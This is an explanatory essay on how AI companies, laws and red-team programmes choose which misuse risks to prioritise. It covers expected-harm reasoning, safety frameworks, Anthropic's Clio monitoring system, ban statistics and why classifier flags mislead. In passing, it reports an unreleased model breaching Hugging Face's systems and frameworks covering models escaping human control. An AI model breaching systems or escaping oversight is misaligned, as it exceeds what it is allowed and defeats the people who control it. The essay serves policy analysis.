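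The finding on software flaws dates from early 2024 and needs revisiting. Anterola and colleagues cite a system of AI agents that found 203 confirmed flaws previously unknown to the software's makers. Defenders can use such systems too, so finding more flaws does not by itself show that the added risk is now high.

Marginal risk depends on the starting point. If ten successive models each increase the existing risk by 10%, no single release looks alarming, but the risk ends up 2.6 times as high. One solution is to keep the starting point fixed. For example, OpenAI's 2025 safety framework considers how much a model helps novices create biological and chemical threats, compared with what they could do using the tools available in 2021.

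The six steps also leave out some things that matter when deciding whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not weigh the benefits of release against the added risk, and does not cover dangers nobody has thought of.

### Stories terrible enough to win

An advocate can push a threat to the top of the list by enlarging the imagined damage until it outweighs any small probability. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) illustrates this problem with a dialogue. An unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal puts the chance that the man has magic powers and will keep his word at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life, and Pascal, unable to find a flaw in the arithmetic, hands over the wallet.

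Narayanan and Kapoor raise a similar objection to estimates of extinction risk from AI. With billions of lives at stake, even a 1% chance seems to justify drastic measures such as halting AI development, so a government might restrict people's freedom because of a number that nobody can justify. A forecaster's track record is little help in judging such estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a forecaster who always gives the true probability with one who does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which is better under a common scoring rule.

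A defender of expected harm can answer by asking how the harm would happen, which the mugger never explains. Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection, and multiply the chances of getting through each. If novices already manage the planning half the time, perfect advice on planning can at most double their overall chance. If attackers have several ways through a stage, the calculation has to include them all, or it will overstate the attack's difficulty. Critics can test or dispute each of these numbers separately, which they cannot do with a single figure for catastrophe.

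Another answer is to put limits on the estimates. In the invented example, the damage is fixed at $1 trillion and can't be raised just because the probability turns out to be low. If the evidence supports a yearly chance between 1 in 800 and 1 in 200, the attack has the higher expected harm throughout that range. If the range runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 200, either harm could rank higher, and research to narrow the range may be the best use of additional funding.

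Limiting how much an outcome can count also creates a problem. Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers a 99.9% chance of ten years instead, then keeps offering ten times as many years for another 0.1% cut in the probability. Each trade looks sensible, but after 50,000 of them the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of getting any extra life. Someone who refuses at some point must hold that even a vastly longer life isn't worth a tiny extra risk. Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory must accept tiny chances of enormous gains in trades like these, turn down enormous gains to avoid a tiny extra risk, or hold that a person can make one improvement after another and still not end up with something better than they started with.

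This is a serious problem for decision theory, but 1 in 500 is far more likely than 1 in 10 quadrillion. People routinely insure their houses against dangers less likely than 1 in 500. Most arguments about AI misuse concern probabilities in this ordinary range, where the main difficulty is estimating them.

Officials can also refuse to act on a threat until the evidence for it reaches some threshold. But if there are ten separate routes to an attack, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance, an official who dismissed each one as too unlikely would overlook a combined chance of about 1 in 1,000, which is large enough to matter. A threshold that requires a past incident also excludes every threat without precedent. A better threshold would require a demonstration, such as a model helping testers complete a step that earlier attackers failed at. Officials could also require less evidence to pay for a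 cheap test than to impose a costly ban.

Low risk estimates need the same scrutiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observe that a tiny probability calculated by an expert is the probability if the expert's argument is sound. Suppose an expert puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in a million, but the reasoning has a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, in which case the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000. The possible error alone contributes a chance of 1 in 100,000, ten times the expert's figure.

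### Adding up harm to different people

Adding up dollars treats 200,000 people who lose $5,000 each the same as one company that loses $1 billion. But $5,000 may be a pensioner's entire savings, while the company's shareholders may barely notice their share of the loss. Measuring harm in money also gives more weight to people who have more to lose. A teenager whose classmates circulate a fake nude image of her may lose no money, in which case the total would leave out the harm to her.

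Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, argues that the way AI policies in Europe, North America and Australia define and calculate risk reproduces existing inequalities. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* acknowledges that limits based on expected harm draw mainly on the principle of utility, and that fairness and human rights are alternatives. Limits can combine utility with these other principles. For example, American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter risk limits where particularly vulnerable people are present, as in schools, hospitals and prisons.

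An AI company or government could likewise give more weight to losses that ruin people, report deaths and sexual abuse separately from financial losses, or guarantee every group some minimum protection before ranking the rest by expected harm. In the invented example, that minimum would give fraud victims a claim to basic safeguards even if the attack ranked first. Fairness can also be a reason to prioritize the rare harm, because the people a rare attack would kill have a claim to protection too, and they cannot lobby for it because nobody knows who they are.

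## What safety frameworks, laws and red-team programmes put first

AI companies publish some of their priorities in safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities a company tests its models for and the safeguards it will add if a model has them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) all concentrate on catastrophic harm. The table shows the misuses for which each company has set a threshold.

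| Company and version | Misuses with a threshold | How bad the harm must be | What the company does at the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones | Catastrophic damage; for novel weapons, consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19 | Filters dangerous exchanges, exempts only trusted users, and keeps looking for ways around its own safeguards |
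| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | "Severe" harm, with a lower level for weapons that could do "significant" harm | Adds safeguards and reviews the remaining risk before outside release |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Withholds the model until safeguards are sufficient; at a higher, "Critical" level, also requires safeguards during development |

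None of the three companies has a threshold for fraud, child sexual abuse material or harassment. Their misuse thresholds depend on what a model could help someone do, so even a large rise in scams written with earlier models would not trigger them.

The companies also differ in which misuses their frameworks cover. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, although its usage policy forbids them. Only Google DeepMind has a threshold for manipulation. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) covers weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. All of these companies also include dangers other than misuse, such as a model escaping human control.

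Google DeepMind comes closest to the expected-harm reasoning of the previous section. Its thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks refer to "additional expected harm" compared with a world without generative AI. But it acknowledges that its assessments often involve subjective analysis, so the phrase does not mean that the company has multiplied probabilities by damages.

Crossing a threshold can disrupt a company's training plans. In August 2026, OpenAI found that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company paused two weeks of training intended to prepare models for release and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. It had also learned that another unreleased model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.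 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023. In September it was still using the Critical threshold, and its *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had met it.

### How OpenAI chooses what to track

OpenAI is the most explicit of the three about how it selects dangers. OpenAI adds an ability to its "tracked categories," which it tests for most closely, if the resulting risk meets five criteria:

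1. Plausible: someone can identify a chain of causes through which advanced AI would lead to severe harm.
2. Measurable: tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm could reach the level shown in the table.
4. Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with those attackers using the tools available in about 2021.
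5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent or repair it once it has begun.

The criteria include neither frequency nor probability, since a plausible chain of causes can still be very unlikely. OpenAI says it set a high bar for severity so that the gravest risks would get attention in proportion to their magnitude. But expected harm depends on probability as well as magnitude, and the trillion-dollar attack in the earlier example would look equally severe under these criteria however unlikely it was.

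Fraud, a common misuse, meets some of OpenAI's criteria more clearly than others. It is plainly plausible, and researchers can measure how well a model writes scam messages. It might count as net new if AI let scammers operate at a scale or cost that was impossible in 2021. Severity is harder to establish, because OpenAI doesn't explain whether small losses to millions of people over several years can be combined to reach the required hundreds of billions of dollars. Fraud also fits the last criterion poorly, because although each victim feels the loss at once, the total grows slowly enough for banks and police to respond.

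A company may leave even a very severe danger off its list of tracked risks because the danger is hard to measure. A nuclear weapon could kill thousands of people, yet in April 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats to its "research categories," which it studies but does not track in the same way. It explained that outsiders cannot fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information, and that anyone trying to build a bomb would struggle to get the material and equipment. What a company can measure depends partly on who is willing to help, and Anthropic has since worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration on a filter for dangerous nuclear conversations.

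The companies consider probability and past cases later, when they decide how strong their safeguards should be. OpenAI considers how likely severe harm is in the setting where people will use the model. Google DeepMind looks at the "historical incidence and severity of related events," so a record of frequent attempts can justify stronger protection. The companies weigh these factors only for misuses already on the list. OpenAI also notes that for new dangers it may need significant safeguards against harms that have never occurred, which fits the earlier point that a few years without an attack prove little.

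### Why persuasion came off one list and onto another

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion, a model's ability to change what people believe. The 2025 version dropped it because, OpenAI said, the risks of persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and many of them needed solutions from society as a whole. OpenAI said it would keep banning the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and would keep investigating influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion.

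Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation. It applies to a model that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and so cause severe harm. The company still calls this threshold exploratory. It also argues against very costly security for such models, because the harm would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself in other ways.

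Researchers can measure at least part of this danger. Google DeepMind (2026) described experiments in which researchers record participants' attitudes and randomly assign them to a group without AI or to one of two groups in which an AI model steers them, explicitly in one and less openly in the other. The researchers then measure participants' attitudes again and observe their behavior. The results can show whether a model changes minds in a study, but someone trying to sway an election would also have to reach many voters and compete with everyone else trying to influence them.

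In May 2026, OpenAI again listed manipulation as a risk, this time in a different document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. The framework covers manipulation, including election interference, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Its definition of severe harm includes incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in losses. That threshold is much lower than the one in the *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) still called the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

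OpenAI thus had two lists, only one of which included manipulation. The law put manipulation on that list but did not change OpenAI's view of how to address it. OpenAI set no ability levels for manipulation, though it had set them for weapons and cyberattacks, and it argued that monitoring after release might work better than testing before it.

### Who handles the everyday misuses

Fraud, harassment and child sexual abuse material fall under separate usage policies, which tell customers what they may not do. Trust-and-safety teams enforce these policies by building filters, investigating suspicious accounts and closing those that break the rules. Anthropic notes that catastrophic risks "are not the only risks we consider important" and refers readers to its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. Google DeepMind likewise presents its framework as one part of Google's wider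 work on responsible AI.

These policies cover far more risks than the frameworks. In 2024, Yi Zeng, Kevin Klyman and colleagues compared 16 company policies with 8 government policies from the European Union, the United States and China. Their study, known as AIR 2024, sorted the risks mentioned in these documents into 314 categories, from fraud and harassment to weapons and privacy violations. Companies have rewritten their rules several times since, so the study no longer describes current policies. It also covers only what the documents mentioned, not enforcement, and a company can prohibit many uses while enforcing only a few of the prohibitions.

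Companies have good reasons to divide the work this way. A trust-and-safety team can see fraud soon after it starts, close the accounts involved and improve its filters before the next attempt. If a model helps someone release a contagious pathogen, closing the account afterwards achieves little, so the safeguards have to be in place before the model's release. Some everyday misuses also come with legal duties. American online services that discover apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to a national clearinghouse, whether or not a safety framework mentions it.

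But the two kinds of rules don't have equal force. In its framework, OpenAI commits to withholding a model if the safeguards against the tracked dangers are inadequate. A group of company leaders reviews the evidence, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. A usage policy places obligations mainly on customers. OpenAI's framework does not require the company to delay a new model because it proves much better at running romance scams.

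Framework commitments also have limits. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic, in its original policy, committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The version adopted in February 2026 separates the company's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace.

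Budgets, staff numbers and records of releases delayed because of everyday misuse would be better evidence of neglect than the lists. Such evidence is scarce, and people dispute even basic facts about staffing. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recorded the company's reply that the team remained. An outsider could not tell from the framework alone which account was right.

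Dividing the work between teams can also leave gaps. The framework team may leave a misuse to trust and safety because it isn't catastrophic, but trust and safety can act only after customers start using the model. Sexual deepfakes, for example, need attention before release, because closing an account doesn't remove images the user has already shared. A company could close that gap by setting a release test for such images without classifying them as a catastrophic risk.

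### What governments ask for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps developers of the most capable models comply with the AI Act. It lists four systemic risks that they must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. The AI Act defines systemic risk partly by whether harm can spread at scale, so many small injuries could in principle qualify.

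California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, took a narrower approach in the same year. It defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The hypothetical fraud from the previous section would not qualify, because its victims lost exactly $1 billion in total and the law requires more. Even if the total were larger, the losses would probably count as many incidents rather than one.

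SB 53 also counts harm only if the model gave expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, escaped its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight. An AI agent that defrauded people on its own could therefore qualify if the damage was large enough. A scam in which a person has a chatbot write each message would not, even though it is the more familiar crime.

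These laws resemble the companies' frameworks, but this is weak evidence that both cover the right dangers, because each influenced the other. GovAI says company frameworks were a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Companies then revised their frameworks to comply with the new laws, as OpenAI did with manipulation. Legislators may have copied the frameworks because the frameworks were sound, or because they were the most detailed proposals available.

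These laws are also only part of what governments do. Fraud was a crime long before chatbots, and in 2025 the US Congress passed a law against publishing sexual deepfakes. A legislator could reasonably write a special law for catastrophic misuse because existing law dealt with it poorly. That argument is weaker where police lack the staff to enforce laws against ordinary crime.

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, with a narrower remit that gave some common misuses more explicit priority. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The government named fraud and child sexual abuse among those risks, along with weapons and cyberattacks, and announced a new team on criminal misuse that would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for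 policing.

The American institute changed its name to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation four months later. The Commerce Department told it to focus on "demonstrable risks," and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. The examples suggest that officials meant something closer to an ability that they could demonstrate in a test. Fraud would have been an obvious choice if "demonstrable" meant that harm had already occurred.

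Earlier American guidance had the same emphasis. In 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology published draft advice on preventing the misuse of powerful models. When announcing it, the agency mentioned child sexual abuse material and nonconsensual sexual images as well as biological weapons and cyberattacks. The next draft, in January 2025, added detailed appendices only on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital-rights group, objected that the guidance took too narrow a view of misuse. The appendices lend some support to this objection, since they left developers with more practical guidance on weapons than on sexual images.

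### What red teams test

Companies usually choose what their red teams test and recruit specialists to decide how to test it. OpenAI tests whether a model can help with five stages of creating a biological threat, from the initial idea to release. To estimate what a determined attacker could get out of a model, its testers use a version that almost never refuses. Specialists may then examine the results more closely, and outside organizations may repeat some tests if the company considers it worthwhile.

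In 2023, Anthropic described spending more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts to learn whether its models could give harmful biological advice. It called the project frontier threats red-teaming and said it was concentrating on national security risks. Finding that a model gives dangerous biological advice can justify more work on biology, but it cannot show that those hours were better spent on biology than on fraud, because nobody tested fraud as thoroughly.

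Other red-team programs are broader. In 2023, OpenAI invited outside experts in child safety, finance, political use and privacy, as well as biology and cybersecurity, to join a testing network. In 2024, Anthropic described working with Thorn, a child-safety organization, and, on elections, with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. Someone who read only the safety frameworks would miss this work. But invitations and partnerships give little evidence of how long testers spent on each subject, or whether a bad result would have stopped a release.

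An outside reviewer can sometimes question which threats a company chose to assess, as well as the results. Anthropic now publishes regular reports on catastrophic risk in which it must explain how it selected the threats it assessed. In some cases it must also give the report to an independent reviewer, who publishes any disagreement with its main claims. The reviewer could argue that Anthropic had left out an important catastrophic threat. But the reports are not meant to cover common misuses, so an argument that fraud deserves more money would be outside their scope.

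Companies also share what they learn about some misuses. In 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed an agreement to exchange information about weaknesses in their models and about threats. The agreement is limited to threats to national security and public safety, so it gives companies little help in stopping a scammer banned by one chatbot company from opening an account with another. Technology companies have a separate program, Lantern, for sharing signals about child sexual exploitation.

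### Reasons the companies give and reasons others suspect

The companies' own documents support three explanations for their choices. OpenAI makes severity an explicit condition, and Anthropic says the purpose of its policy is to address severe risks. OpenAI also requires that risks be measurable, and its treatment of nuclear weapons shows that it sometimes acts on this requirement. Legal duty explains why manipulation returned in OpenAI's 2026 document.

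The remaining documented reason is tractability, how much a company can do about a problem. OpenAI used this argument when it said that persuasion needed solutions from the whole of society. Google DeepMind similarly recommends less than the strictest security for models that can help with cyberattacks, because defenders can use automation too. These considerations are reasonable, but a company could apply them selectively. A developer also needs laboratories, suppliers and police to help stop biological terrorism, yet none of the three companies drops the subject for that reason.

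Commercial interest is harder to establish as a motive. The companies openly consider competition and cost when deciding how strict to be. OpenAI says it may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones, but only under conditions that include announcing the change publicly and remaining more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind weighs security against "costs to innovation." These passages show that business considerations can influence how strong a safeguard is, but not that a company prioritized biological weapons over fraud to make money.

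Critics who suspect such a motive point out that few paying customers need help with dangerous pathogens, so companies lose little business by refusing it. Restrictions on persuasive writing would affect advertisers, campaigners and many ordinary users. Warnings about catastrophic abilities may also make a product sound impressive. Critics infer the motive from what the companies stand to gain, and some of the companies' decisions count against it. Restrictions on cyberattacks inconvenience the security professionals who buy these models, and pausing Astra's training was costly for OpenAI.

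OpenAI moved nuclear threats to a lower tier because it could not study them properly, although few weapons are as widely dreaded as nuclear bombs. That decision also does not fully fit the suspicion that companies simply follow the most frightening stories. Dread might still have influenced which threats the companies considered. To show that, a critic would need records from the time of the choice, such as an internal comparison in which a company decided not to prioritize a common misuse despite evidence that it did more expected harm than the threats chosen and that a release test would have prevented more of that harm.

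## What AI companies' usage data show

Anyone checking whether an AI company neglects a common misuse needs to know how common that misuse is. The company's records are the most direct evidence, but it keeps them mainly to run its service and catch offenders, and the data it publishes are rarely suited to comparing one misuse with another.

### How companies detect misuse

Much of the detection is automatic. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes classifiers, versions of its Claude models that each monitor conversations as they happen for a particular kind of violation. The company also checks uploaded images against databases of known child sexual abuse material. Staff then investigate some suspicious accounts.

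A classifier can miss abuse that is spread over many accounts. One request for search keywords is harmless, but many accounts asking for keywords on the same topic may be part of a spam operation. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of the same name that Anthropic built to find such patterns without having staff read millions of conversations. A model summarizes each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then groups summaries with similar meanings, and a model gives each group a title and description. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio put 94% in the right broad category. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

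When Anthropic uses Clio for general research, it protects privacy by discarding groups of conversations that come from only a few accounts. In safety investigations it keeps these groups, and authorized staff can trace them back to the accounts. Staff have found a spam network this way, as well as a set of accounts producing sexual role-play with identical prompts and people reselling access to Claude. They also looked for political misuse before the 2024 US elections. Most of the election-related activity they removed was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which is lawful but against Anthropic's rules.

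Clio also exposed mistakes in the classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how concerning each conversation was and compared the ratings with the classifiers' flags. The two broadly agreed, but the classifiers had wrongly flagged some requests for résumé help, programmers' questions about security, and discussions of monsters' combat statistics in Dungeons & Dragons. They had also flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group devoted to "unconstrained" role-play on sensitive themes. A count of flags would therefore include some harmless conversations and miss many possible violations.

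Clio can't establish what a user intended or what they did after the conversation. It finds only patterns that recur across many conversations, so Tamkin and colleagues say it is not useful for spotting a single case of extreme misuse. A company that relied on Clio alone to set priorities would learn a lot about spam but might miss a single user trying to make a weapon.

### Eleven million bans

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). It published no breakdown of the bans, so it is unclear how many were for fraud, hacking, spam or anything else. The same page does break down the company's reports of child sexual exploitation by how it found the material.

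The total number of bans has also changed too abruptly to be a measure of misuse. Anthropic (2025) counted 1.1 million bans in the second half of 2024 and 690,000 in the next six months. Anthropic (2026) counted 1.45 million in the second half of 2025. The total then grew almost eightfold in half a year. Misuse may have risen sharply, but Anthropic may also have gained users, improved its detection or enforced its rules more strictly. One spammer can open thousands of accounts, so the number of offenders may have grown much less than the number of bans.

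Some of the banned users may have had no harmful purpose. Anthropic doesn't offer its services in certain countries, including China, and its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) announced tighter rules for companies controlled from such places. A programmer in Shanghai who uses Claude to repair a shop's website is breaking Anthropic's rules, but few people would equate that programmer with a fraudster. In August 2025, Anthropic cited only its usage policy when explaining its bans. By January 2026, it also cited its policy on regions and its terms of service. The new wording can't by itself explain the jump to 11.4 million, because the much lower total published in January came with the same wording.

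Appeals provide limited evidence of how many bans were mistaken. In the first half of 2026, users filed 398,000 appeals and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, about 11% of the number appealed. But only 3.5% of bans were appealed. Some innocent users probably opened a new account or went to a competitor instead, while many spammers had no reason to draw attention to themselves, so the error rate among bans that weren't appealed could be higher or lower than 11%.

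### A close look at 832 accounts

Anthropic has published far more detail about a much smaller group. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarized each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of attackers' techniques, which produced 13,873 observations.

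The 832 accounts were fewer than one in 1,700 of those Anthropic banned during the study period, since it banned 1.45 million for all reasons in the second half of 2025 alone. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) explains that the company chose these accounts because it had enough detail about the attackers' techniques. Someone who works on malicious software for weeks leaves more to analyze than someone who asks one question and gives up, so the sample probably overrepresents persistent attackers.

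Most of the users wanted help preparing an attack. The study found that 560 of them, or 67.3%, sought help with malware, while only 54, or 6.5%, used AI to move through a network they had already broken into. Ranking these activities by frequency would put malware far ahead of moving through a network, even though the latter was the strongest sign of a high-risk attacker. The 54 users who did it had an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

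Guru and colleagues based this score on how threatening the person seemed, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. They added these elements rather than multiplying them, as an expected-harm calculation would, so that working malware would score high even if nobody had yet found a victim. That makes sense for deciding which accounts to investigate, but they acknowledge that the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. The score also partly reflects what the model did for the attacker, so the higher scores of people who used AI during live break-ins are unsurprising.

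The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues took this as evidence that attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, and noted that requests for help inside compromised systems had become more common. They also acknowledged that better detection may have contributed, since a team that gets better at finding serious attackers will record a higher share of them even if nothing else changes. The percentages also can't show that the total number of attackers grew, because the study includes only accounts with enough detail.

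The highest score, the maximum of 100, went to a suspected state-sponsored espionage group. It had used 30 techniques, compared with a median of 16, but dozens of medium-risk attackers had used about as many and several low-risk ones had used more. The group stood out because it had built software that let the model carry out many stages of the operation with little human direction, and the standard catalog had no entry for this. Counting techniques therefore missed what made the group dangerous, and more data in the same categories would not have revealed it.

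### How threat reports choose their cases

AI companies also publish threat reports on individual operations they have stopped. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers seven areas, including scams, cyberattacks, surveillance and biological misuse. Anthropic warns that the cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. The fact that scams and biological misuse each have a section is therefore no evidence that they are equally common.

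OpenAI's reports have a similar slant. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), from February, contains seven case studies: four influence operations, two scams, and one group that sought information about Americans. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) added two influence campaigns in June, and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) added another in August. OpenAI also stopped a scam operation in Cambodia that month, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. In October, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two more influence campaigns. The total is nine influence operations and three scams.

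These reports don't show that propagandists outnumber scammers three to one. The two campaigns in the June report attracted almost no engagement, but OpenAI said they mattered because of what they revealed about the operators' intentions. OpenAI said the Russian campaign in August probably reached small audiences too, but that its "elaborate construction" set it apart. By contrast, one of the February scams, a fake dating agency aimed at young men in Indonesia, was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month.

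This selection suits the purpose of the reports, because an investigator at another company learns more from an unfamiliar method than from another ordinary romance scam. But readers who treat the cases as a representative sample will misjudge how common each misuse is, just as people do when they judge dangers by newspaper coverage.

It is also unclear from the reports how much harm the operations did and what AI contributed. In the dating scam, OpenAI relied mainly on what the scammers had typed into ChatGPT, which suggested that they were taking thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify this, and people reporting to a boss may exaggerate. In one of the October influence cases, Russian operatives ran a fake research center in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of the center's published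 material appeared to be original work by local employees, who did not seem to know who they were working for.

### Spotting scams and running them

OpenAI has made one rough estimate of how often people use ChatGPT for scams, a common misuse. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as they use it for scams. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) adds that people use it to identify and avoid scams millions of times a month.

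These figures imply that scammers use ChatGPT at least hundreds of thousands of times a month. If people checked for scams two million times a month, and there were three checks for every use by a scammer, scammers would have used ChatGPT about 670,000 times. A lower ratio would mean more uses by scammers. This is a much better indication of how common scams are than three published cases, but it is only an indication, because OpenAI did not explain how it made the estimate or whether it counted messages, conversations or users.

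The estimate may also undercount scammers. A person who asks ChatGPT whether a suspicious text message is genuine reveals that the conversation is about a possible scam, but most scammers' requests are for simple tasks, such as translation, that can hide their purpose. OpenAI describes a "gray zone" of requests that could be innocent or abusive depending on context, and says it looks for patterns of behavior instead of judging single messages. The company may still never recognize a scammer who asks only for polite translations.

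Even an accurate ratio would not show that ChatGPT prevents more fraud than it assists. Someone who checks a message may avoid one loss, or may have been about to delete the message anyway, while a scammer can send a translated message to thousands of people. To compare the benefit with the harm, OpenAI would need to know how much money people lost or kept because of these uses.

### Why rare misuse produces mostly false alarms

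Rare misuse is hard to measure, even with a very accurate classifier. In a hypothetical example, 100 of 10 million chats with a model are harmful. The company's classifier catches 99% of harmful chats and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones. It therefore flags 99 harmful chats and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct.

The same classifier works well for a misuse that is a thousand times as common, as the table shows.

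| Invented example, 10 million chats | Rare misuse | Common misuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Truly harmful chats | 100 | 100,000 |
| Harmful chats flagged | 99 | 99,000 |
| Harmless chats flagged | about 10,000 | 9,900 |
| Share of flags that are correct | just under 1% | about 91% |

If a company published only the number of flags, readers would think the common misuse was about 11 times as frequent as the rare one, when it is 1,000 times as frequent. Flag counts can therefore exaggerate a rare threat even if nobody at the company is biased.

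The company can correct the count if it knows the classifier's error rates:

Harmful chats ≈ (flags − false-alarm rate × all chats) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

For the rare misuse, this gives (10,099 − 10,000) ÷ 0.989, or about 100. But the correction is extremely sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If that rate were 0.101% instead of 0.1%, the classifier would produce 10,100 flags without a single harmful chat. An error of one-thousandth of a percentage point could therefore add about 100 harmful chats to the estimate or hide 100 real ones.

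Having people or a second classifier check the flags would help. If a second check kept 99% of the harmful chats and only 1% of the harmless ones, about 98 harmful and 100 harmless chats would remain, and nearly half the flags would be correct. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but a second classifier may well flag the same Dungeons & Dragons battle that the first flagged by mistake.

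Checking the flagged chats also reveals nothing about the harmful chats the classifier missed. To find those, the company would have to examine a random sample of the unflagged chats. By the rule of three, finding no harmful chats in a sample of 3,000 rules out only rates above about 1 in 1,000. Ruling out rates above 1 in 100,000, the true rate of the rare misuse in the example, would take a sample of 300,000 with no harmful chats. For fraud, a sample of a few thousand might be enough.

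### What public chat logs add

Researchers without access to company records can study conversations that users agreed to share. The best-known collection, WildChat, was gathered by offering people free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for their data. *WildChat* (2024) reports that one automatic filter for toxic content flagged 8.12% of users' messages and another flagged 6.05%, but only 3.73% were flagged by both. At least one filter therefore flagged 10.44%, so estimates of the share of toxic messages could range from under 4% to over 10%, depending on whether both filters or just one must flag a message.

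None of these percentages measures the rate of misuse. A toxicity filter detects things such as insults and sexual content, so it may flag a novelist's violent dialogue but miss a polite scam letter asking a pensioner for her bank details. A count of toxic messages is therefore likely to understate fraud in particular.

The share of conversations removed as toxic is much higher in a later, larger version of the collection, though a few automated users sending the same prompt repeatedly could greatly change that share. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) used the public part, about 3.2 million conversations that remained after WildChat's creators removed 1.54 million, almost a third of the total, as toxic. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in daily activity late in the collection period, apparently because much of the traffic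 was not ordinary conversation, and excluded everything from September 2024 onward.

The people who contribute to public logs are also unusual. LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of a million conversations, came mostly from a website where visitors compare models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes these as evaluation sessions, with many explicit prompts and attempts to provoke the models. Someone who asks a chatbot how to steal a car may only be testing whether it will answer. Careful criminals are also unlikely to choose a service that publishes its users' conversations.

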